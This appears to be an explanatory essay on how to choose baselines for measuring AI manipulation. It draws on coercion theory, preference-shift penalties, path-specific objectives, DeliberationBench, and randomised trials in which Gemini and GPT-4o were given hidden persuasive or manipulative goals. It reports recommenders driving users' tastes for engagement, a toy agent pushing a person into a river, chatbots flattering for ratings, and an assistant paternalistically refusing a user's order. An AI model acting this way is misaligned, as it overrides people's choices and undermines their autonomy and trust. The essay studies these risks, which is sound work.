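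They object to default actions because a default action can never count as harmful. A doctor might follow clinical guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm, even though the drug plainly made the patient worse. Richens and colleagues answer that the default should be no treatment when the question is whether the drug harmed the patient.

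This dispute matters for AI systems because "standard practice" is an attractive baseline for the companies that build them. If every shopping assistant promotes the plan that pays the highest commission, an assistant that does the same has no measurable effect relative to that baseline. Every company could then show that its own product harmed nobody by this measure, even if the practice harmed millions of people.

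Neither account includes a method for finding the right default. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people who disagree about a case, such as a doctor ending the life of a patient in great pain, can trace their disagreement to their choice of default. But they can't then use the definition to settle it.

### What usually happens and what people are owed

Theories of coercion have the same difficulty. In *Coercion*, Kiener describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if she doesn't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make her better off if she does. Both definitions need a baseline. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished a *statistical* baseline, the course of events one would normally expect, from a *moral* baseline, the course of events morality requires.

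A robber's demand for money at gunpoint is a threat whether we compare it with what usually happens or with what should happen, since people neither expect to be shot nor deserve to be. The two baselines disagree in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave does as he asks. His proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what should happen.

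In a milder case, a companion app might send a user reproachful messages every evening, then promise to stop if she renews her subscription. She would be better off than usual if she renewed, but the app should not have sent the messages at all. A measure that uses her usual evenings as the baseline would count the promise as a benefit.

Nozick thought we should use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. Critics objected to letting her preferences decide the baseline. The normal course of events is also an unstable baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has made them a poorer offer rather than a threat.

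Alan Wertheimer (1987) defended a *moralised* view, on which a proposal coerces only if it is wrongful and the victim is entitled to give in. Someone told to damage a car or lose her arm may be entitled to damage the car, but she isn't entitled to kill to stop her flowers being trampled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted several baselines and chose between them depending on what was at issue.

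The dispute over baselines for coercion also applies to manipulation, because anyone who measures manipulation by its effects must choose as a baseline either what people can expect or what they are owed. The two concepts still differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes emotional manipulation from its account of coercion by stipulation, and someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint may be reasoning perfectly well.

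### A moral baseline for manipulation

Suppose the assistant should give its customers a balanced comparison. The next table shows the average change in each person's probability of picking A, measured from three baselines. In the middle column, the rival makes its pitch only if the assistant stays silent.

| What the assistant does | Compared with silence | Compared with the rival's pitch | Compared with what it owes |
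|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 | 0.2, or 0.4 if the rival steps in |
| Gives the comparison | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Pitches A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The middle column gives the honest comparison the highest score and the pitch a score of 0. The last column does the reverse. It also counts silence against an assistant that should have given advice, and it gives the pitch the same score whether or not a rival was waiting. An assistant can't improve its score by making people dependent, copying the rest of its industry or leaving an old lie uncorrected, because it still owes people the same things.

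Defenders of moralised views of coercion add that only a moral baseline explains how we use the word. On their view, an employer coerces an employee if he threatens to fire her unless she sleeps with him, but not if he threatens to fire her unless she does her work. They also think that, in many cases, pressure invalidates consent only if it is wrongful. Kiener notes that many of their opponents concede a related point: a theory of coercion without moral terms can't directly explain when coercion excuses an act or invalidates consent. If we call an assistant manipulative to justify cancelling a contract it sold, we need a moral judgment somewhere in the argument.

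A moral baseline doesn't have to be circular either. A rule that advisers must disclose their commissions and describe both plans accurately doesn't mention manipulation. We could first decide what a paid adviser owes a client, then measure how far an assistant's influence departed from that standard.

The case against starts from the fact that people can disagree about that duty. Suppose an analyst believes that a sales assistant's only duty to customers is to tell them the truth, and that everything in the pitch for A is true. She considers the pitch permissible, so it can serve as its own baseline and scores 0. A colleague who thinks the assistant owes customers a balanced comparison gets 0.4 from the same data. The scores differ because the analysts already disagreed about the assistant's duty, so no further experiment on customers could bring them together.

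The definition also becomes circular if we describe the duty as a duty not to manipulate. Opponents of moralised views think these views get the explanation backwards even when they avoid that mistake. We want to be able to say that the pitch was wrong *because* it manipulated people, but on a moralised view we have to know that it was wrong before we can call it manipulation, and by then the label adds little.

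A moral baseline also makes justified manipulation hard to describe. Opponents of moralised views say that a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is justifiably coercing him. Similarly, most people would approve of someone tricking a confused relative into leaving a burning house, and would still call it manipulation. But if the rescuer owed the relative a rescue by any means available, the trick scores 0 against a moral baseline.

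These objections are strong against using a moral baseline to discover manipulation, but weaker against using one to check whether a system meets an agreed standard. A regulator that requires balanced advice can reasonably use balanced advice as its baseline. A researcher who wants to know how a system affects people should separately report its effects compared with silence, a rival and an honest adviser, so that readers who disagree about the system's duties can still use the results.

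A measurement can still depend on value judgments when its formula leaves morality out. Carroll and colleagues point out that even apparently neutral baselines involve such judgments. If people would have become more polarised without a recommender, using that course of events as the baseline means treating their polarisation as acceptable. Using silence as the baseline likewise means assuming that an assistant owes people nothing more than to leave them alone.

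Some theorists of coercion try to do without a baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes accounts that look at how the victim's situation changes from accounts that look at the coercer. One account of the second kind, which Kiener attributes to Scott Anderson, holds that one person coerces another by using greater power to restrict what the other can do. The equivalent for manipulation would be to examine an assistant's methods, such as whether it lied or hid its commission, as the propensity measure from Akbulut and colleagues does. This works even if a rival was waiting to tell the same lie, because the assistant still lied. But it doesn't measure how far the lie moved the people who believed it.

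## Other baselines: natural change of preferences and considered judgment

Two other baselines depend on the person rather than on what the system does or owes her. One is how her preferences would have developed anyway, and the other is what she would conclude if she thought the matter over under good conditions.

### Natural preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use the term *natural preference shift* for how a user's preferences would change without a recommender's influence. Ideally, this is how her tastes would develop if she could see everything on the platform and had time to take it all in. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so Carroll and colleagues approximate the shift with a recommender that picks items at random.

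They want platforms to estimate how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it. A platform can't observe preferences. It only has records of the lists it showed people and what they clicked on, so the method has to assume how people choose. It assumes that an item is worth $u\cdot x$ to a user, where $u$ describes her preferences and $x$ describes the item, and that she is more likely to choose items that are worth more to her.

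A neural network then learns to estimate a user's current preferences from her past lists and clicks. The researchers train it so that its estimates, combined with the assumed rule, predict her next click as well as possible. To test a new recommender, they have it produce a list, and then they simulate the user's click, add that click to her history and repeat. They estimate the natural shift by doing the same with the random recommender.

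They measure a recommender's departure from the natural shift by

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb E\big[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{nat}}\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$, $u_t$ is her preferences at that point, and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ is the preferences she would have had naturally. The measure therefore compares how much she values her choices with how much she would have valued them if the recommender had not changed her.

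Suppose an advertising campaign changes the preference of 400 of 1,000 customers from plan B to plan A, so that 900 now prefer A, and the assistant then gives everyone the balanced comparison. As before, 900 people get the plan they now want. But only 580 get the plan they would naturally have wanted, because 40 of the 400 converts end up with B. If the right plan is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the departure is 0.9 − 0.58 = 0.32 per person. The pitch for A scores 0 because it changes people's choices but not their preferences.

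Carroll and colleagues also used the idea in training. They rewarded a recommender for the value of a user's choices according to her current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally.

They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. All the users started with similar tastes. Certain tastes made users easier to predict, so a recommender could earn more reward by moving users towards those tastes. The researchers compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximised only the next reward, with long-term ones, which used reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward over a session.

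| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with the added terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users' tastes towards one spot. Judged by their natural preferences, what they chose there had negative value. The added terms prevented most of this but cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The high total in the last row is expected, since that recommender was trained to maximise it.

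A real platform would have to train and evaluate recommenders on the learned model of its users, so the paper also tests this. The long-term recommenders trained this way had true totals of 3.36 without the added terms and 15.52 with them. The learned model estimated these totals at 7.17 and 15.15. It ranked the two recommenders correctly, but greatly overestimated the total for the one without the added terms, which changed people most.

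Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the simulation so that recommenders would do better by changing users' preferences, and that real preferences change for more complicated reasons. Random recommendations are also a questionable stand-in for no influence. In the simulation, random recommendations shifted users' tastes too, in the opposite direction from the ordinary recommenders. On a real platform, if one party's supporters had uploaded most of the election videos, random recommendations would mostly show those videos, and a drift towards that party would count as natural.

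The baseline is also deliberately cautious. As with Harms's score, true news about plan B's prices would count as much as the advertising campaign if it changed the same people's preferences. The researchers accept such false alarms because they treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate a recommender, not as proof that it did harm.

### Path-specific objectives

Penalties discourage a system from changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead propose removing what the system gains by changing them. They call part of a system's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to cause harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for a designer to decide which beliefs are best. A share price may be another,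 because the law can forbid deliberate attempts to move it.

A *path-specific objective* counts only the payoff that doesn't run through the delicate state. The designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and works out how the delicate state $Z$ would develop after it. Every possible action $a$ then gets the payoff it would have earned if the delicate state had developed in that way:

$$\text{score}(a)=\mathcal U(a,\,Z_{\bar a}).$$

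This is the nested counterfactual from the definition of an instrumental control incentive, now used as a training target. Changing $Z$ can't improve the score, because the score doesn't depend on the change.

Suppose the assistant earns 1 for every sale of plan A. If we treat the customer's choice as delicate and silence as the default, every message scores 0.5, because we calculate the score as if half of all customers pick A whatever the assistant says. The assistant then has no reason to pitch A or to avoid pitching it, so if it also earns a fee for each pitch, it will pitch A to everyone.

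Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the natural course of the delicate state. The designer can simulate what would happen under a policy she trusts, use a rule of thumb for how the state usually changes, or hold the state at its current value. They consider the first the most principled. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't provide the information the objective requires, so the designer has to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

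The first test was a small game in which a person stood on the short path to an ice cream. The program earned 10 points for reaching the ice cream by the short path and 1 for taking the long way. With ordinary training, the best strategy was to push the person into a river and take the short path. When the person's position was treated as delicate and held fixed, the program took the long way. It still took the short path if the person ended up in the river by accident, so it could respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

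For the second test, they used the simulated news service from the experiments on short-sighted systems. They treated readers' interests, but not their loyalty to the service, as delicate, since earning loyalty with good recommendations seems fair. All three ways of setting the natural course slowed the change in readers' interests without meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

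In this simulation, even random recommendations changed readers' interests, because readers become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations changed those interests faster, because they showed each reader the same topics more often.

Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But if the articles someone finds most interesting would also radicalise her, a recommender could radicalise her just by accurately predicting what interests her. It is hard to prove that a state is stable, though a single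 example can show that it isn't.

### Changing people without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), had already objected to an earlier version of this approach, which rewarded a recommender for the clicks it would have received if users' opinions had not changed. They imagine an online game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, decides the weapon was the reason, and buys it. To remove the incentive to change her opinion, we could score each match by what she would have bought if she had kept her original opinion of the weapons.

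This works if the opponent carries either a plain sword or an equally good one that is flashy and expensive. Seeing the flashy sword changes only the player's opinion of it, so with her original opinion she would buy the cheaper one. The system then gains nothing by showing her the flashy one.

If the flashy sword is replaced with a mace, a player who watches an expert use it comes to think more highly of maces and also learns how to fight with one. The system needs to predict what she would buy if she had learned the skill but kept her old opinion, and its records include no such player. Those records fit equally well whether players buy maces because of their new opinion or because of their new skill. If the system attributes the purchases to opinion, the method works. If it attributes them to skill, it predicts that she would buy the mace even with her old opinion, so it keeps showing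 maces to new players.

More data might not solve the problem. The few players who learn the skill without changing their opinion could be unusual. For example, one could be an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then choose everyone's opponents based on her behaviour.

In the comments, a co-author of the criticised paper agreed that a system can influence people as a side effect, and had started writing "instrumental control incentive" instead of "control incentive" to make the distinction clearer. A commenter argued in reply that the danger goes further, because a system could learn to act as if it were trying to manipulate people.

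Another commenter gave an example where the method helps. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves as soon as she declines one. She clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but if she reads it, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later one. On average, five panda posts get 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks, and five cat posts get 0.97. If the system has to assume that her opinion of pandas won't change, it predicts only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts and shows her cats. But if every available post would change her opinions, no method of choosing between the posts can leave them unchanged.

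### Which of a person's preferences should count?

A system that serves people's preferences needs a way to choose which ones to serve if they can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier and her later preferences.

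In the paper, $\theta$ stands for a state of mind a person could be in, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which scores whatever happens. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to all of these reward functions. For example, suppose a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would value seeing one at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he values seeing each further one at 100. This case is normatively ambiguous because his original preferences favour never showing him conspiracy theories and his later ones favour always showing them.

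If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, it loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and gains from the third onwards. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. We can't judge from these numbers alone whether this is wrong, because the same numbers could equally apply to a child who hates piano lessons until she has learned to play.

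Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for what such a system should maximise.

| Criterion | Whose judgment of the outcome counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can hold her to preferences she has outgrown |
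| Natural shifts reward | The person's as she would have been without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on her natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if her preferences follow their natural course | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one set of preferences the designer considers correct | Requires someone to decide which set is correct |
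| ParetoUD | That of every set of preferences she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Some existing systems resemble the first two. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning collect clicks as they go, so they roughly maximise real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to final reward. Chatbots may flatter people partly because flattery can raise these ratings.

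Using fixed preferences to judge a system doesn't stop it from changing people. The paper borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he is. Judging the outcome by his natural preferences, the ones he would have had without the assistant, could lead to the same result, because he would have kept his ambition.

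Having a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. It rules out slow methods of influence and leaves the system less time to benefit from influencing people, but it also leaves out later harms that would count against a strategy. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but loses readers' trust over time.

The last criterion, which the researchers devised themselves, starts from *unambiguous desirability*. A policy $\pi$ meets this condition if it does at least as well as the null policy according to every set of preferences the person could come to have:

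$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_0)\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward measured by $R_\theta$. ParetoUD picks a passing policy that no other passing policy can improve on for one set of preferences without doing worse for another.

This resembles non-obstruction but can be much stricter. Suppose a customer wants plan A, and the assistant has no way to change that. The balanced comparison passes because it raises her chance of picking A from 0.7 to 0.9. Now suppose the assistant could also run a campaign that would make her want B. Wanting B becomes one of her possible states of mind, and the comparison is harmful judged by that preference because it lowers her chance of picking B from 0.3 to 0.1. The comparison now fails even if the assistant never runs the campaign. It would still satisfy non-obstruction, which assumes that a customer who wanted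 B would act on that preference.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either settle for caution that often amounts to doing nothing or judge which influence is acceptable. They are still fairly hopeful, because people help one another without a complete theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

### What a person would conclude after reflection

Choosing a privileged reward requires a reason to rank one set of preferences above the others. An obvious candidate for the top-ranked set is the preferences a person would have after careful reflection. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004, is a well-known version of this idea for humanity as a whole. Under this proposal, an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

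To use reflection as a baseline for influence, we have to specify a procedure $r$, including the information a person would get, how long she would have and whom she could talk to. Let $J_r$ be what she would conclude at the end of it, on some numerical scale. If her view is $b_0$ before a message and $b_1$ after it, the message brings her closer to her considered judgment when

$$|b_1-J_r|<|b_0-J_r|.$$

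Suppose that, after reflection, every customer would choose the plan that suits her, so the baseline probability of that choice is 1. The actual probability is, on average, 0.3 below the baseline if the assistant is silent, 0.1 below if it gives the comparison and 0.5 below if it pitches A to everyone.

This baseline can distinguish a true warning from a false one, which natural preference shifts and Harms's score could not. If plan B's prices really will double, good reflection would take that into account, so telling people about it brings them closer to their considered judgment. A lie about the prices takes them further away. The baseline also doesn't reward an assistant for undoing its own good influence.

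However, it depends only on where people end up. An assistant that lied to a customer would get the same credit as one that explained the plans to her, as long as both led her to the right plan.

Reflection may also lead the same person to different conclusions. Suppose someone is choosing between a pension that pays more and one that avoids investing in weapons. She might choose the first if she starts by thinking about her retirement, but the second if she starts by thinking about weapons. An analyst could accept any conclusion that reasonable reflection might reach, but this would leave a lot of steering uncounted. If reflection could leave someone anywhere from 20 to 80 on a 100-point scale, a system could move her by 60 points without leaving the accepted range.

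The result of reflection also depends on where it starts. If Bob reflects after the recommender has changed him, he may use his new beliefs to judge the evidence and end up more convinced of them. Starting from his earlier beliefs avoids this, but something shaped those beliefs too, perhaps another recommender.

Whoever sets the conditions has some control over the result. A reading list on the two plans might include their prices but leave out how often customers complain about each plan. If the company that sells plan A chose the list, its assistant's pitch might closely match the resulting "considered judgment".

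Finally, the baseline can seem to justify paternalism. Alice may well endorse her request for healthy food on reflection, and an assistant could cite this when it refuses to order her lunch. But she might also conclude, on reflection, that she wants to decide what to eat even when she decides badly. A fair procedure would have to take into account how she wants to be influenced as well as what she wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about how one's preferences change.

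Considered judgment carries less risk of paternalism if we use it only to evaluate influence after the fact. The claim that someone would have chosen plan B after reflection doesn't imply that an assistant may push her towards it.

### Explanation and understanding

Checking whether a conversation improved someone's understanding might be easier than predicting the result of ideal reflection. In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Armstrong suggests that explanation differs from manipulation only in leaving the person with a better understanding, and that understanding is hard to measure. He also worries that rewarding an AI for improving people's understanding means rewarding it for bringing about particular states of mind, which comes close to rewarding manipulation.

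One reader replied that, by this reasoning, a teacher who wants her students to understand something is manipulating them. Teachers also seem to measure understanding well enough. The reader suggested defining what counts as an explanation and allowing only that, much as a secure computer system blocks everything it isn't set to accept. This could be safer than a list of forbidden tricks, because a capable system might find one that isn't on it.

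Another commenter argued that better understanding isn't enough to rule out manipulation. For example, suppose a customer expects plan A to be worth 1 and plan B to be worth 2, when their true values are 0.5 and 0.67. She overrates both but prefers the better one. If the assistant gives her accurate information about B alone, her estimate for B falls to 0.67 while her estimate for A stays at 1. Her beliefs are now more accurate, but she switches to the worse plan. An assistant that did this on purpose would be manipulating her, even though the information it gave her was accurate.

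The commenter's point also applies to reflection. The information brings the customer's beliefs closer to what she would conclude on reflection but takes her choice further from the one she would make, so an analyst needs to measure both. Comparing the assistant's message with a neutral statement of the same facts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the assistant misled her by choosing which facts to give.

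Armstrong thinks there is no boundary between explanation and manipulation, but that extreme manipulation is still recognisably different from explanation. In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, he therefore suggests banning certain practices and giving an AI values close to ours, so that it has less reason to manipulate us.

### Comparing language models with deliberative polls

Nobody can observe ideal reflection, but researchers have observed people's views before and after organised discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one method for this, the *deliberative poll*, in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, who then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. The organisers then survey them again to see how their views have changed.

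*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses these changes as a standard for judging the influence of language models. It takes 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 393 to 962 participants each. About half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each of them one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the others talked to it about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the only instruction to the models that discussed policy was not to reveal their name or maker. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

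On a scale of 0 to 10, the average absolute change in participants' answers was 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. To compare the models with the polls, the researchers calculated the average shift in support for each proposal. The two sets of shifts were positively correlated for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). There was no significant association among people who had talked about travel.

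The correlation also held within groups of people who shared a party or an initial opinion. The six models had similar effects on participants' views, even though participants rated them quite differently. For example, they rated GPT-5 as less accurate and less enjoyable than most of the others.

People's opinions moved closer together in the polls but not after conversations with the models. The standard deviation of opinions, a measure of their spread, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a political opponent would, but they didn't test this.

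The two sets of shifts agree, which is some evidence that these models, when behaving as they usually do, don't push people in directions that an informed and varied group would reject. It is weaker evidence that any particular conversation was good for the person who had it.

One reason is that a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by 1, 0 and −1 points. A model that changed it by 3, 0 and −3 points would correlate perfectly with deliberation, despite having three times the effect. So would a model that changed it by 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 points, which is half a point higher than deliberation for every proposal.

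People can also move in the same direction as a poll without getting closer to its conclusion. If the public has already absorbed the arguments that persuaded participants in 2019, a further shift in that direction could take people past the point where deliberation would have left them. The researchers excluded topics such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the polls.

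Averages can also hide individual changes, as they do with the balanced comparison. The different effects on polarisation show that two processes can produce the same average shift and still change a population in different ways. A poll estimates what a *group* would think after discussion, so it can't show what a particular person would conclude.

Hewitt and colleagues warn that models and deliberative polls may change minds by different means, and they advise against training models to match the polls. A model could learn to produce the right average shifts through flattery or pressure. They also acknowledge that experts have to select the briefing materials, and that deliberative polling comes from a Western liberal tradition whose standards not everyone shares.

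Disagreement with a poll would not prove manipulation either, since a model might give people relevant facts that the poll's materials left out. The researchers recommend examining each large difference, especially where the model's influence would benefit its developer. A good overall correlation could hide such a case. For example, a chatbot might follow the polls on taxes and energy but make people less willing to restrict how chatbots use personal data.

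## Randomised experiments with language models and what they compare against

Researchers can't observe what someone who talked to an AI system would have thought otherwise, but they can observe what similar people think without it. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people either to talk to the system or to a *control condition*, such as a chat about something else, which serves as the baseline. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference between their results comes from what the researchers gave them.

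Researchers usually ask for people's views before and after the conversation. Suppose customers' average rating of plan A rises from 50 to 70 after they talk to an assistant that promotes it, while the average in a control group rises from 50 to 54 after a chat about travel. The estimated effect is (70 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 16 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes change that would have happened anyway, for instance because people think harder about a question the second time they see it.

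Gausen, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses the same comparison to define influence. She says an AI system influences people if it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. Other tests, such as checking whether a model refuses to manipulate people or having it talk to a simulated user, need fewer resources. But these mostly measure what the model writes, and Gausen considers randomised trials the best way to find out how it affects people.

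### Gemini and one-sided information cards

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave their view on a scale of 0 to 100 by rating their support for a policy, splitting a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, or choosing between two food supplements.

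About a third of participants then read a set of information cards. The rest discussed the question with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In the *explicit steering* condition, the researchers told Gemini to pursue a hidden goal using particular manipulative techniques. In the *non-explicit steering* condition, they gave it a hidden goal but didn't ask it to manipulate anyone, and told it not to invent information or deceive. "Steering" here means the instructions given to the model, not its influence on people.

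Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up or risk part of a bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The study counted a belief as *flipped* if someone started on the opposite side from the model or cards and crossed the midpoint. It counted a belief as *strengthened* if someone started neutral or on the same side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below come from the study's participant counts.

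| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, non-explicit steering | Gemini, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
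| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy, both versions of Gemini changed more beliefs and led more people to sign petitions than the cards did, but donations did not differ significantly. On finance, both changed far more beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus. On health, neither had a significant effect on what people did, and Gemini without the instruction to manipulate strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards.

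Gemini's effect looks much smaller on health than on finance because the cards it was compared against were more effective on health. The cards strengthened 58% of beliefs on health and 17% on finance. With explicit steering, Gemini strengthened 59% on health and 49% on finance, so its effect relative to the cards was 1 point on health and 32 points on finance.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked well because they looked like reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions. The cards may not be the whole explanation, because participants also found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health.

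The cards also argued for one side, so the experiments measured how much a conversation adds to a one-sided set of written arguments. In the two-plan example, suppose a leaflet for plan A would get 80% of customers to pick it. The assistant's pitch, which gets 90%, has an effect of 10 percentage points compared with the leaflet and 40 compared with silence.

People in India differed significantly from people in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to act on questions of health and policy, although their beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons combine the conditions, so they don't show whether people in India respond differently to Gemini in particular.

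### Manipulative techniques and changed minds

The same experiments allow a comparison of how often Gemini used manipulative techniques (propensity) with how much people changed (efficacy). In the policy conversations, a second language model checked every response for eight such techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and maligning an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's responses with explicit steering and in 8.8% without it.

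Yet the outcomes on policy were almost the same. Because Gemini's instructions were randomised, this is fairly good evidence that telling it to manipulate people added little to its influence there. The instruction did raise the share of flipped beliefs on health from 41% to 55%, and the share of strengthened beliefs on finance from 42% to 49%. The study didn't count techniques in those conversations, so we can't tell how closely their use was related to the changes in belief.

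Akbulut and colleagues also looked at techniques individually. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. This doesn't show that fear puts people off, because Gemini may have used it when someone was already resisting, which would make it look ineffective even if it helped. The researchers also tested many such correlations without adjusting for the number of tests.

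Manipulative techniques are hard to count. The model that counted them agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with other human raters on only 57% of a harder set. The share of responses with a manipulative technique roughly doubled when Gemini talked to simulated people instead of real ones, reaching 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that detect manipulative language can be used to gauge how far people's beliefs move. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. GPT-4o had a hidden aim in some conversations and none in others. The aim was either harmful, such as making the person more dependent on it, or benign. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

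The researchers then scored every conversation using instructions from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the change in belief, none of them significant. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.137.

The changes in belief were partly predictable, so they were not just noise. When Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each person's final rating, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. The models had the advantage of knowing the person's initial rating, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. Their predictions were still wrong by about 15 points on average.

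We should also expect low correlations because even a perfect detector of influence would match each person's total change only loosely. A trial can estimate the average effect on a group, but each person's before-and-after change mixes the system's influence with changes she would have made anyway. The results are therefore good evidence that these scores don't measure how far someone's beliefs moved, but weaker evidence that manipulative techniques have no effect.

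Detecting such techniques can still help the person in the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal, and some saw notices about its manipulative tactics during the chat. The beliefs of people who saw the notices moved an average of 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for those who saw none. Both groups talked to the manipulative chatbot, so the difference of 12 points is the effect of the notices. The 15.3 points are a before-and-after change, part of which might have happened without any manipulation.

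### AI against expert persuaders

The UK AI Security Institute has run trials of AI influence with nearly 100,000 people, according to Gausen. About 16,000 of them played games in which they had a reason to keep information from AI systems, and the systems were better than humans at extracting it. Another 77,000 took part in a persuasion study, in which leading models had effects of 12 to 16 percentage points. The researchers could also train small, openly available models to be as persuasive as the leading ones, so testing a model as released may understate how persuasive others could make it.

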